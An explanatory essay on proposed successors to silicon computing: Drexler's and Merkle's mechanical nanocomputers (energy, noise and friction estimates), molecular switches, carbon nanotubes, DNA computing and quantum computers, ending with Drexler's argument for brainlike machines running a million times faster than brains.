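The order of the last two steps matters because if an input rod withdrew its knob while the output rod's spring was still stretched, the output rod would snap forward and the spring's energy would turn into heat. Electronic circuits waste energy in the same way when a transistor turns on with a voltage across it. Resetting the rods in reverse order avoids this loss, and whole rows of gates can work this way as a retractile cascade.

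### The register and the cost of forgetting

A computer also has to keep results from one clock cycle to the next. The gates lose their results when they retract, so Drexler added registers that each store one bit. *Nanomedicine* describes a simplified register, in which a small ball sits in a slot with a movable barrier across the middle. The ball represents 0 on one side of the barrier and 1 on the other.

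Writing a new bit takes four steps:

1. The barrier drops. Thermal motion carries the ball back and forth along the whole slot, so its position no longer reveals the old bit.
2. A rod with a spring pushes the ball into the 0 end.
3. To write a 0, the barrier simply rises again. To write a 1, an input rod first enters from the opposite end and pushes the ball back against the spring, and then the barrier rises to trap it there.
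4. The spring rod withdraws. If the register now holds a 1, the compressed spring gives back the energy that the input rod put into it.

The second step is the erasure. A ball that moves freely along a slot of length x pushes on the end with an average force of kT/x, just as the molecules of a gas push on a piston. Squeezing the slot from its full length L to half that length takes

work = ∫ (kT/x) dx, from L/2 to L = kT ln 2

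This is exactly the Landauer limit, and all of it becomes heat. Squeezing more slowly does not reduce it. In the third step, however, the spring can return the energy the input rod puts in, because the ball's position is known.

### From gates to a logic array

Drexler combined gates by arranging the rods in a grid called a programmable logic array. Input rods cross a set of middle rods, and the middle rods cross a set of output rods. The designer chooses the function by deciding which crossings have knobs and where the knobs sit.

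For example, an array can test whether two bits, A and B, differ. One middle rod can slide only if rod A has moved and rod B has not, and a second can slide only if rod B has moved and rod A has not. The output rod can slide only if neither middle rod has moved, so it slides when A and B are equal and stays still when they differ.

The array needs three strokes, one each for the input, middle and output rods. *Nanomedicine* gives a switching time of 0.1 nanoseconds for the registers. If each stroke takes that long, three strokes forward and three back take 0.6 nanoseconds. At a billion clock cycles per second, that leaves 0.4 nanoseconds per cycle for storing results. Drexler also proposed a linkage that computes simple functions in one stroke. In the OR version, any input rod can push the output rod without moving the other inputs.

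### The benchmark processor

Drexler's benchmark design combines these parts into a processor of 10^6 interlocks, 10^5 logic rods and 10^4 registers. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres on a side and has a mass of about 10^-16 kilograms. It runs at about 10^9 operations per second on 60 nanowatts, where an operation is one instruction. *Nanomedicine* also calls this speed a gigaflop, which would require the processor to complete a floating-point calculation in every clock cycle.

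The listed parts occupy about a quarter of the cube's 64 million cubic nanometres. The interlocks take up 16 million, at 16 cubic nanometres each, and the registers another 0.4 million, at 40 each. The remaining space has to hold the clock, the supporting structure, the cooling channels and a flywheel that stores energy between strokes.

The power figure can be rebuilt in the same way. *Nanomedicine* gives a loss of 0.013 zJ per gate in each clock cycle, about 0.003 kT. If every register erases its bit once per cycle at the Landauer limit, the budget looks like this:

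| Part | Number | Loss per cycle for each | Power at 10^9 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocks | 10^6 | 0.013 zJ | 13 nW |
| Registers | 10^4 | 2.9 zJ | 29 nW |
| Everything else, by subtraction | | | 18 nW |
| Whole processor | | | 60 nW |

The figures for the parts are consistent with the total, since the remaining 18 nanowatts would cover friction in the registers and losses in the clock. The gate figure could not be much higher, because gates that lost ten times as much energy would use 130 nanowatts by themselves, more than the total.

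Dividing 10^9 instructions per second by 60 nanowatts gives 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule. At that efficiency, a machine matching Bostrom's range for the brain, 10^14 to 10^17 ops, would use between 6 milliwatts and 6 watts. Merkle had assumed about 10 watts for nerve signalling alone. The comparison treats one instruction as equal to one of Bostrom's ops, which he did not define.

The processor has a hundred interlocks for every register, but the registers still use more than twice as much power as the interlocks. Running the processor at a tenth of the speed would less than double its efficiency, if the losses other than erasure fell in proportion for each operation. The gates and the remaining parts would then use only 0.3 nanowatts together, but the registers would still use 2.9, and the processor would execute 3.1 × 10^16 instructions per joule. However slowly it runs, it cannot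 exceed about 3.5 × 10^16 instructions per joule while it erases 10,000 bits per instruction.

According to *Nanomedicine*, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operation, which erases fewer bits, could cut the energy per instruction by a factor of at least 100, though the clock would be slower. The benchmark uses 6 × 10^-17 joules per instruction, so a hundredfold cut would leave 6 × 10^-19 joules, enough to erase about 200 bits. The computer would have to restore the old contents of nearly all its registers by running the computation backwards instead of erasing them.

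Merkle's 1989 estimate for rod logic, about 1 zJ per operation, is 77 times the later figure for a gate. Part of the difference is due to speed, because Merkle assumed a stroke of 50 picoseconds. If the loss is proportional to speed, doubling the stroke time to 0.1 nanoseconds only halves it, so most of the improvement must have come from changes to the design or to how the loss was calculated. With a loss of 1 zJ per gate, the benchmark processor would use about a microwatt and perform about 10^15 instructions per joule.

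*Nanomedicine* also sketches a simpler machine that might be built first, with 2,000 interlocks, 100 registers and a clock speed of 1,000 cycles per second. It would be comparable to the Intel 4004, a 1971 microprocessor with 2,300 transistors. The suggested size, a cube 33 nanometres on a side, includes only the gates and registers. If the other parts took up the same share of space as in the benchmark, the cube would be about 52 nanometres on a side.

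### Heat in a solid block

Sixty nanowatts in such a small volume is a power density of about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, which limits how large a solid block of these processors can be. Such a block would give off as much heat every 7 milliseconds as the same volume of TNT releases when it explodes. Without cooling, it would warm by hundreds of degrees in a millisecond.

A single processor gives off its 60 nanowatts through a surface of about one square micrometre, or 6 watts per square centimetre, which ordinary cooling can easily handle. Cooling becomes difficult when many processors sit side by side, even with refrigerant flowing through Drexler's branching pipes at close to the speed of sound. Running the processors at a tenth of the speed would cut the power density by a factor of about 19, to 5 × 10^10 watts per cubic metre.

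### Thermal noise and errors

At room temperature every part of the machine vibrates, and a rod that stretches or shifts too far can block a path it should have left open. The size of the vibration depends on stiffness. For a part held in place with a stiffness s, the standard deviation σ of its position is given by

σ² = kT/s

For example, a rod 50 nanometres long and one nanometre square, made of material as stiff as bulk diamond, would have a spring constant of about 20 newtons per metre. σ would then be about 0.014 nanometres, a tenth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A real rod would be less stiff, because its surface atoms and the gaps between its knobs contribute little, but the movement could still be small compared with the size of a knob.

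Larger displacements become rare very quickly. The chance of a displacement beyond some distance d falls roughly as

exp(−s d² / 2kT)

An error rate of one in 10^12 requires a margin of about seven standard deviations. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, explained that Drexler had chosen this rate as a design objective. It would be a poor choice for the benchmark processor, whose gates together perform 10^15 operations per second, because the processor would make about a thousand errors every second and need constant error correction.

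Merkle's simplest remedy was to make the parts twice as big. Stiffness grows in proportion to size, so the exponent at least doubles and the error rate falls from 10^-12 to 10^-24 or lower. Merkle expected it to be much lower. If the allowed displacement d also doubles, the exponent grows eightfold and the rate is about 10^-96. Cooling the machine to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen would reduce the rate to below 10^-40. Merkle also noted that Drexler had allowed for 16 inputs and 16 outputs on one rod, and that the stretch between the most distant pair limited the rod's reliability. Shorter rods with fewer crossings would help on their own.

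These remedies have a drawback, since doubling every dimension multiplies the machine's volume by eight. But an exponential improvement is worth a fixed increase in size, and thermal vibration does not seem to rule out rod logic. The machine can also fail in other ways. Drexler's *Nanosystems* separately treats thermal bond breakage, damage from light and damage from radiation, and stiffer rods are no safer from a passing particle that breaks a bond.

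### Friction and the quantum objection

Bennett and Landauer pointed out that an abacus needs static friction, because without it random thermal motion would move the beads. Static friction exerts a minimum force even at very low speed, so an abacus always uses some minimum energy. Rod logic holds its rods in place with springs and stops instead of friction. The rods can in principle slide on surfaces so smooth and stiff that almost no static friction remains.

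The remaining loss is drag, which increases with speed. A moving rod sends out sound waves and scatters the heat vibrations travelling through its surroundings. Squeezing a part also warms it, and some of that heat leaks away before the part expands again. Drexler calculated these losses and several others in *Nanosystems*, and his figure of 0.013 zJ per gate depends on them.

Critics in online discussions of the book raise the most technical objection to that figure, arguing that it is too low to be believable. They start from the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics. The collisions that slow a moving part also jostle it at random, so a given amount of drag implies a definite amount of noise. The springs and clock that hold a rod in place have their own drag and noise.

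Quantum mechanics sets another minimum. A mechanism that confines a rod to within a distance Δx, and responds to deviations at a rate B, must exert a fluctuating force of at least about

ΔF = ħB / (2Δx)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A defender of the design tried B = 10^10 per second and Δx = 0.7 nanometres, the displacement that would cause an error. The minimum force is then just under 10^-15 newtons, about a millionth of the forces that drive the rods, and the objection seems to disappear.

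The main critic replied that those numbers were too generous, because a rod that regularly strayed as far as the error threshold would constantly produce errors, and the mechanism would have to respond within about 10 picoseconds. With B = 10^11 and Δx = 0.07 nanometres, the minimum force is a hundred times larger. The critic accepted that even this force would not dislodge a rod, but objected that the thermal noise implied by Drexler's drag was only a few times larger than the quantum minimum. Ordinary mechanisms at room temperature are far noisier than quantum mechanics requires, so the critic concluded that the real drag must be much higher. The critic later argued for a minimum loss 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

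The defender gave a reasonable explanation of why the rod stays in position. When it reaches the end of its stroke, a knob presses against the housing, and that contact can be almost as stiff as a chemical bond. But this does not show that the drag is as low as Drexler calculated. The critic's argument is also incomplete, because a device can be unusually quiet without being impossible. The objection is best treated as a reason to think the energy figure could be wrong by a few powers of ten. The table shows how much such an error would matter if the losses outside the gates stay at 47 nanowatts.

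| Assumed loss per gate in each cycle | Processor power | Instructions per joule | Power for 10^17 instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 zJ (Drexler's benchmark) | 60 nW | 1.7 × 10^16 | 6 W |
| 1 zJ (Merkle's 1989 figure) | 1.0 µW | 9.6 × 10^14 | 105 W |
| 1.3 zJ (100 times the benchmark) | 1.3 µW | 7.4 × 10^14 | 135 W |
| 13 zJ (1,000 times the benchmark) | 13 µW | 7.7 × 10^13 | 1,300 W |

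The critic's lower estimate is close to the figure Merkle published in 1989. Even at the higher estimate, a machine that matched Bostrom's highest figure for the brain would use only about as much power as an electric heater. But the power density would rise to 2 × 10^14 watts per cubic metre, so the processors would have to run much more slowly or be much further apart. The critic agreed that larger and slower rods would eventually work, but doubted that they could compete with transistors.

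### Knobs that might stick

Chemists also worried that two clean surfaces can bond when they touch, and a knob that bonded to its neighbour would jam the gate permanently. Drexler responded by choosing surfaces with no free bonds. In a diamond-like rod, a hydrogen atom would cap each carbon atom with a spare bond, and two surfaces capped this way repel each other when pressed together.

A rough calculation supports him. A force of one nanonewton acting over a tenth of a nanometre delivers 10^-19 joules, about a seventh of the energy needed to break a carbon–hydrogen bond. Reactions sometimes need less energy than breaking a bond completely, so this is reassuring but not conclusive. The calculation also assumes a perfect surface. A single missing hydrogen atom leaves a reactive site, and a processor with a million interlocks has a great many places where an atom could be missing.

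Two experiments in 1996 used nanoscale moving parts, though neither tested a rod-logic gate. At IBM's laboratory in Zurich, James Gimzewski and his colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push football-shaped carbon molecules back and forth along a step in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. The molecules slid repeatedly at room temperature without sticking permanently. Another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across, worked it with an atomic force microscope, and noted its similarity to Drexler's OR gate.

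### Links and joints instead of rods

Merkle later returned to mechanical computing with a design that uses stiff bars and hinges instead of sliding rods and knobs. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) showed how to build a complete computer from these parts. They stay connected all the time, which avoids the worry that knobs could stick when their surfaces meet and separate.

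The basic element is a parallelogram. Two side bars of equal length stand on a fixed base, and a third bar joins their tops. The frame can stand upright to represent 0 or lean to one side to represent 1. It still moves freely if a designer adds another side bar of the same length, parallel to the first two, but a bar at a different angle jams the frame because the bars would swing the top in different directions.

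A "lock" uses this jamming as an interlock between two parallelogram frames joined by a connecting bar. When both frames stand upright, the bar is parallel to the sides of both, and either frame can lean. When one frame leans, the bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the sides of the other, so that frame cannot move. If 0 means upright and 1 means leaning, the lock can be in the states (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1), but never (1,1).

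A "balance" turns locks into logic. It is a bar with a hinge at each end and another in the middle, and each end connects to a lock. The gate works in three stages:

1. All the inputs start at 0, and both locks are free.
2. A data input moves one of the two locks, which immobilises the end of the balance connected to it.
3. The clock pushes the middle of the balance. Only the free end can move, and its movement becomes the output.

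Each bit is represented by two bars, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. Locks and balances can be combined to make a NAND gate and a reversible Fredkin gate. For memory, a clock with four overlapping phases moves a bit from one cell to the next, and a ring of four steps stores one bit. When the clock runs backwards, the data travels back through the cells. The phases also prevent forces from building up across a large machine, because a push travels at most two cells before it meets a lock that cannot move.

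In a molecular version, the bars would be stiff carbon structures and each hinge would turn on single chemical bonds. Merkle and colleagues took their friction figure from a 2017 study by Tad Hogg, Matthew Moses and Damian Allis, which simulated a single rotor turning in a housing. Rotating one joint by about a radian at 100 million cycles per second loses about 2.4 × 10^-27 joules. A lock has several joints, so Merkle's team estimated that a complete lock would lose about ten times as much, 2.4 × 10^-26 joules, which is roughly 1/170,000 of kT at room temperature.

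The loss is proportional to speed. At the benchmark processor's billion cycles per second, a lock would lose 2.4 × 10^-25 joules, still about 50 times less than Drexler's figure for an interlock. But the molecular lock in the 2018 paper has nearly 400 times the volume of an interlock. It contains 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres.

The estimate covers little besides friction in the joints. The simulation modeled the rotor in isolation, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledged that attaching it to bars or placing other rotors nearby could change its drag. Each joint also has to turn past small energy barriers, and the machine has to recover the energy this takes. To keep the total loss so far below kT, the whole computer would have to use reversible logic.

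The clock may be the hardest part. To check the forces on the bars, the team assumed that half the mass of a lock swings back and forth at up to 6.3 metres per second. At that speed, the moving mass has a kinetic energy of 1.8 × 10^-20 joules, more than 700,000 times the estimated friction loss. The clock has to supply and recover that energy in every cycle. If it failed to recover two millionths of it, the clock would waste more energy than the joints do.

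The quantum objection to rod logic applies here too. Slower operations lose less energy, and the energy lost multiplied by the time taken is constant. Merkle and colleagues put this constant at about 10^-34 joule-seconds for a logic operation, which is almost exactly the reduced Planck constant. The equivalent figure for an interlock in the benchmark processor, at one nanosecond per cycle, is about 100 times larger, and critics considered even that suspiciously low.

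The design has one practical advantage over rod logic in that larger versions need no molecular parts. Merkle and colleagues designed a demonstration model with 3D-printed bars on a pegboard, and a version that bends thin strips of silicon instead of turning hinges. They calculated that with strips two micrometres wide, a chip 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as the Intel 4004. They had not yet built a working computer of either kind.

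## Molecular electronics, nanotubes, DNA and quantum computers as successors to silicon

Drexler and Merkle analysed mechanical logic in great detail, but Moravec and Kurzweil expected other devices to replace silicon, including quantum dots, single-molecule switches, carbon nanotubes and quantum computers. Affordable brain-equivalent hardware was still twenty or thirty years away, and many people in the industry expected silicon to stall before then. Their forecasts therefore needed a successor to silicon to explain how exponential growth would continue.

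### How the forecasters filled the gap

Kurzweil (2001) based his explanation mainly on history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. He found five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per $1,000 had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling about every year by the time he wrote. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off before another took over. He expected the integrated circuit to reach its limit no later than 2019, and he thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next.

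His main example was the carbon nanotube. A cubic inch of nanotube circuitry, he wrote, would be a million times more powerful than the human brain. In scenarios he had published in 1999, three-dimensional nanotube lattices were a common form of circuitry by 2019, when a $4,000 computer matched a brain.

Kurzweil gave no calculation with the cubic-inch figure, but the cooling rates that limited Drexler's computers can be used to check it. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second), so the cubic inch would perform 2 × 10^22 per second. Drexler's branching coolant pipes could remove about 390 kilowatts through the cube's surface of about 39 square centimetres, which allows 1.9 × 10^-17 joules per calculation, or 6,700 times the Landauer limit. If a calculation takes 500 gate operations, each gate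 operation can dissipate only 13 times the limit, and using nanotubes does not guarantee such low dissipation. Kurzweil later raised his claim to 100 billion times the brain's power. At that speed, the pipes could remove less heat per calculation than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, so the circuits would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

John Walker, who had wanted more investment in molecular electronics a decade earlier, dismissed Kurzweil's appeal to three-dimensional circuits, nanotubes and quantum computing as "arm waving" in *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, on his website Fourmilab. He asked for more about how engineers would develop these technologies. He also objected to a note in which Kurzweil extended the shrinking trend past the nanometre, to parts much smaller than atoms. Kurzweil reasoned that if engineering at the nanometre scale was practical in 2032, engineering at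 a thousandth of that scale should follow in about 2072.

The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. It contains only four replacements, and in the best-known, the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, manufacturers were already selling hearing aids with transistors before they built computers from them, whereas in 2001 nobody was selling nanotube circuits for any purpose.

Moravec expected chip makers to keep improving their existing methods for about ten years, until a single chip with many processors could run more than 100,000 MIPS. That is a thousandth of his figure for the brain, so matching the brain would take another ten doublings. Over that period, he thought, chips would gradually fill with quantum dots and single-electron transistors, made in advanced versions of the same factories. He expected these devices to be more than a thousand times denser than the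 circuits of 1998, and possibly a thousand times faster. Single-molecule switches might pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, but his timetable for humanlike robots did not depend on them.

A single-electron transistor controls current by means of a tiny conducting island. Adding one electron to the island takes an energy of

e²/2C

where e is the electron's charge and C is the island's capacitance. Until a control voltage supplies this energy, no further electron can enter. The energy has to be well above kT, or heat alone will push electrons across. For a sphere 10 nanometres wide in empty space, it is about 5.6 kT at room temperature, which fits Moravec's statement that such devices would work at room temperature once they shrank to about that size. Surrounding the sphere with glass reduces the figure to 1.4 kT, however, so a practical island must be only a few nanometres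 wide. Stray charges nearby also change the voltage at which each device switches, and nobody found a way to make millions of them behave alike. Quantum dots instead found uses as light sources in displays and as components of experimental quantum computers.

Bostrom drew a more limited conclusion than Kurzweil from the same history. Computing had moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to chips, and he saw no reason why flat silicon chips should be the final step. But he pointed out that exponential growth must eventually end, because a given volume and amount of energy can hold only a limited amount of information, and even a civilisation spreading through space at a fixed maximum speed gains volume only as the cube of time. He left quantum computing, qualified with a "maybe", to his note on the longer term, along with molecular nanotechnology.

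His warning that feasibility studies cannot supply dates applies to half of his own timetable. He trusted Moore's law to hold until about 2012. The dates for his low estimate of the brain's computing power fall within that period, but those for his high estimate, 2015 to 2024, fall after it and assume that a successor to silicon, or a further improvement to it, would arrive on schedule.

### Molecular switches and crossbar memories

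Proposals for molecule-sized transistors date from the mid-1970s, according to *Carbon nanotube transistors* by Franklin, Hersam and Wong. In an ordinary transistor, current flows through a channel, and the voltage on a nearby gate turns it on or off. Researchers spent decades trying to use organic molecules as the channel. The molecules were unstable and hard to attach wires to reliably, and the gate had too little control over the current.

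Geometry is part of the problem with the gate. Franklin and colleagues give the rule that a channel should be more than three times as long as its scale length, a distance that depends on the thickness of the channel and of the insulation between it and the gate. A channel one nanometre long would need a scale length of less than a third of a nanometre, about the width of an atom.

A crossbar memory does not need a gate inside the molecule. One set of parallel wires crosses another, with a layer of switchable molecules between them, and each crossing stores a bit as high or low resistance. To write a bit, the circuit applies half the switching voltage to a wire in one set and half, with the opposite sign, to a wire in the other. Only the molecules where the two wires cross receive the full voltage. To read the bit, the circuit applies a smaller voltage and measures the current. With 400 wires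 in each set, 800 wires can address 160,000 bits.

In 1999 chemists at the University of California, Los Angeles, and engineers at Hewlett-Packard built simple logic gates from such junctions. The switching molecules were rotaxanes, in which a ring is threaded on a rod. Each junction could change state only once. Hewlett-Packard had already shown how a computer might tolerate the many faults expected in molecular circuits. Its experimental Teramac machine contained about 220,000 hardware defects, but software found them and routed the computation around them. In 2002 the company announced a 64-bit molecular memory that occupied about a square micrometre.

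Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported in 2001 that he had made transistors whose channel was a single layer of organic molecules. Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell then noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments were identical, even in their random noise. An investigating committee found misconduct in at least 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs dismissed Schön in September 2002. His results had seemed to show that a gate could control a layer of molecules. Without them, the problem that had held up molecular transistors for decades was still unsolved.

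The crossbar work did not depend on Schön's results, but in 2004 Hewlett-Packard researchers reported that some of their junctions switched the same way when the special molecules were replaced with simple ones that had no switching mechanism. The metal contacts were probably responsible. Work on rotaxanes continued elsewhere, and in 2007 a team from Caltech and UCLA built a 160,000-bit memory with 10^11 bits per square centimetre. Many of the bits were defective, so the team tested for them and avoided using them. Silicon flash memory has since passed that density by stacking more than 200 layers of cells.

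A crossbar of simple switches also cannot amplify a signal. Each stage of logic weakens the voltage, so a processor would still need transistors to restore it. Resistive memory still uses the crossbar design, with metal oxides in place of the molecules, and several manufacturers now sell it as small memories built into other chips.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. Its atoms form hexagons, not pentagons as Kurzweil wrote. Some nanotubes are semiconductors, and in 1998 groups at Delft and IBM used single tubes as the channels of transistors. A voltage on the gate changed the current by a factor of at least 100,000. These transistors do the same job as silicon ones, so designers can use them in familiar circuits.

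Several large semiconductor companies investigated nanotubes in the 1990s but lost interest when making circuits from them seemed too difficult, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. After 2004 many researchers turned to graphene, the flat form of the same material, although it has no natural "off" state.

The angle at which the graphene sheet rolls up determines whether a carbon nanotube is a semiconductor. If the angles are random, about a third of the tubes behave like metals, as Franklin and colleagues explain, and a gate cannot turn them off. One tube carries only about 10 microamperes, so a fast transistor needs several side by side. If it has ten unsorted tubes, the chance that none is metallic is (2/3)^10, or less than 2 percent.

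Manufacturers therefore have to sort the tubes. Optical tests can confirm a purity of about 99.9 percent, but high-performance chips need more than 99.9999 percent. Even at that purity, a chip with a billion transistors of ten tubes each would have about 10,000 transistors with a metallic tube. The tubes must also lie parallel, ideally 2 to 5 nanometres apart. Tubes that are too close interfere with one another's response to the gate, while too wide a spacing leaves the transistor with too little current. By the time of the review, the best methods for covering whole wafers had achieved spacings of 5 to 10 nanometres, and they left traces of the polymers used in sorting.

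In 2013 Max Shulaker and his colleagues at Stanford nevertheless built a working computer from 178 nanotube transistors. It ran at about 1,000 cycles per second. It had only one instruction, but because that instruction included a condition, the machine could perform any computation given enough time and memory. Shulaker said the work showed that nanotube computing was "indeed scalable", Hsu reports in *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors*.

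His group's next machine had more than 2 million nanotube transistors and 1 million memory cells, stacked on a layer of silicon circuitry, according to Physics Today's *the carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional*. It used the nanotube transistors mainly to detect gases and process the readings. Science News' *A chip made with carbon nanotubes, not silicon, marks a computing milestone* describes a 16-bit processor from 2019 with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, the first chip to run programs on thousands of them. Its designers avoided the combinations of gates that metallic tubes disrupt most, so they could use tubes that were only 99.99 percent pure. The chip has more transistors than Intel's 1971 processor but fewer than its 1978 processor.

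These researchers projected far smaller gains than Kurzweil did. Shulaker thought that nanotube processors could run three times faster than silicon ones on a third of the energy, according to PBS's *A microprocessor made of carbon nanotubes says, “Hello, World!”*. That would be a ninefold improvement on a standard measure of efficiency, the energy of a switch multiplied by the time it takes. Franklin and colleagues report a projected gain of up to seven times over the 2-nanometre generation of silicon. Either figure is about three doublings, or a few years of progress at the pace of the 1990s.

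Philip Wong, one of Shulaker's colleagues, suggested a much larger gain, telling Stanford Bio-X that computers combining the new materials with three-dimensional design could ultimately be 1,000 times more energy-efficient than anything built from silicon. If the transistors contribute a factor of ten or less, most of the gain would have to come from placing memory and logic close together. Silicon chips can use the same idea, but nanotubes have an advantage because engineers can add them at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the wiring underneath.

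A commercial foundry has since made nanotube transistors on full 200-millimetre wafers. In 2024 a group at Peking University built a small neural-network processor from 3,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than in the 2019 chip. Commercial computers still use silicon processors in 2026.

### DNA computing

Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, first solved a mathematical problem with DNA in 1994. His problem involved seven cities joined by 14 one-way roads. The task was to decide whether a route existed from a given starting city to a given final one that passed through every city exactly once. He solved it in five steps:

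1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 DNA bases. For each road, he made a strand that combined the second half of one city's sequence with the first half of the next city's.
2. He mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each road strand with strands complementary to the cities. These held matching road strands end to end while an enzyme joined them, which produced long molecules representing random routes.
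3. He copied only the molecules that began and ended at the right cities.
4. He sorted these by length and kept those with 140 bases, the length of a route through seven cities.
5. He extracted the molecules that contained the first city, then from those the ones that contained the second, and so on. Some DNA remained at the end, so a valid route existed.

Adleman estimated that about 10^14 joining operations had taken place in the second step, and he thought 10^20 was plausible with more DNA. He also calculated that one joule could power 2 × 10^19 such operations, or 50 zJ each, which is 17 times the Landauer limit and far below anything in electronics at the time. But the experiment took about seven days of laboratory work, so the 10^14 operations averaged about 170 million per second. That is roughly the speed of a good desktop computer of the 1990s, though each operation only joined two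 strands.

The amount of DNA required is a more fundamental obstacle, because the method makes a molecule for every candidate route. If two roads leave each city, a map of n cities has about 2^(n−1) routes of the right length from a given start. The table gives the total mass of one double-stranded copy of every route, at 20 base pairs per city.

| Cities | Candidate routes | Mass of DNA |
|---|---|---|
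| 7 | 64 | Negligible |
| 70 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.9 kilograms |
| 100 | 6 × 10^29 | 1.4 million tonnes |
| 150 | 7 × 10^44 | About 40 percent of the Earth's mass |

The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis made this objection in 1995, when he calculated that a 200-city version of the experiment would need more DNA than the mass of the Earth. The number of routes also grows exponentially for an electronic computer, but a good program can rule out huge groups of them without checking each one. In 1998 such a program solved a closely related problem, finding the shortest tour of 13,509 American towns and cities.

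In 2002 Adleman's group used DNA to find the single solution to a logic problem with about a million possible answers, though an ordinary computer could search that many in a moment. Later researchers mostly gave up competing on speed and designed DNA circuits that process chemical information directly. In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at Caltech reported a DNA neural network that learned to classify 100-bit patterns from examples. Such circuits typically take hours to produce an answer, but they can work where a silicon chip cannot, inside a test tube and perhaps eventually a cell.

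### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. A set of n qubits can be in a superposition of all 2^n possible values, and one operation acts on all those values. Moravec compared this to an exponential number of computers working at once. But measuring the qubits yields only one of the values, at random, and destroys the rest. He explained that the programmer therefore has to make the contributions of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce one another.

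Programmers know how to arrange this only for certain problems. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used codes. It takes exponentially fewer steps than simple trial division because factoring has a hidden repeating pattern that interference can reveal. Lov Grover's 1996 method applies to any search but gains much less, needing about 0.8√N steps to search N possibilities. A 56-bit encryption key has 7 × 10^16 possible values, and Grover's method would find the right one in about 210 million steps. Doubling the key's length restores nearly all of the original difficulty.

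Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's on a search with no structure to exploit. Some tasks gain even less. A quantum computer can at most halve the number of times a list must be consulted to find out whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s.

For this reason, no single number of ops can describe a quantum computer's speed. A quantum computer might factor in an hour a number that would take a conventional computer a billion years, but it would not speed up other programs by the same amount. Simulating a brain means repeatedly updating billions of cells, with each update depending on the last, and no known quantum method gives a large general speed-up for this. A quantum computer might help more if the brain itself relied on quantum effects, as Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose proposed. Bostrom considered that implausible,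 and he assumed ordinary computation in his estimates for the brain.

The hardware also developed differently than Moravec expected. In 1998 experimental machines had three or four qubits, and he thought the most promising approach was nuclear magnetic resonance, which stores qubits in the spins of atomic nuclei. Each molecule in a liquid acts as a small computer, and the experimenter reads the average signal from an enormous number of molecules. At room temperature the spins point in almost random directions, so each added qubit roughly halves the useful signal. An IBM team used seven qubits to factor 15 in 2001, but the method could not be scaled up much further.

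Most later machines use superconducting circuits or individually trapped atoms. Moravec wrote that a thousand or more qubits could tackle problems far beyond any conventional computer. In 2023 IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits, but they made errors far too often for long calculations. To suppress errors, designers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In December 2024 Google reported that this worked on a 105-qubit chip. The error rate fell by about half each time its engineers enlarged the grid of qubits storing one logical qubit, from three by three to five by five and then to seven by seven. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit code would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week.

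Error correction also makes each operation slow, which matters most when the quantum method saves relatively few steps. Suppose a conventional machine checks 10^14 possibilities per second, while each step of Grover's search takes a millisecond because it runs a whole checking program on logical qubits. Both machines would take two years to search about 6 × 10^21 possibilities, and the conventional machine would finish first on any smaller search.

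## The argument from speed: minds a million times faster

In the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler argued that a machine built like a brain, but from molecule-sized electronic parts, would think about a million times faster than a person. Later writers used the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities but far greater speed. Apart from assuming that a machine can do what a brain does, the argument is mostly arithmetic.

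### Drexler's calculation

Drexler began by comparing the switching and signal speeds of brains and electronics. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, responds in about a thousandth of a second, and experimental electronic switches in 1986 were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals are about a million times faster. He took the smaller ratio as the limit and concluded that a brainlike electronic device should run about a million times faster than a brain.

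Synapses change strength as the brain learns, and whole synapses form and disappear. Drexler therefore gave each switch that stood in for a synapse its own mechanical nanocomputer, which would direct molecular machinery to adjust or rebuild the switch. In a note to the chapter, he calculated that about 10^15 nanocomputers would occupy 0.3 cubic centimetres and their memory another 0.3. The wires could be a hundred times thinner than the brain's fibres and would occupy only about 0.01. He concluded that the whole structure would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. Signals would then travel about a tenth as far as in a brain, which raised his estimate of the speed to more than ten million times the brain's.

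His later work does not support that volume. In the note, each nanocomputer fits in a cube about 67 nanometres on a side, but the benchmark processor he published in 1992 has about 210 times that volume. The same number of benchmark processors would fill 64 cubic centimetres and use 60 megawatts at full speed. A much simpler processor, with a few thousand interlocks, might still fit in the original space.

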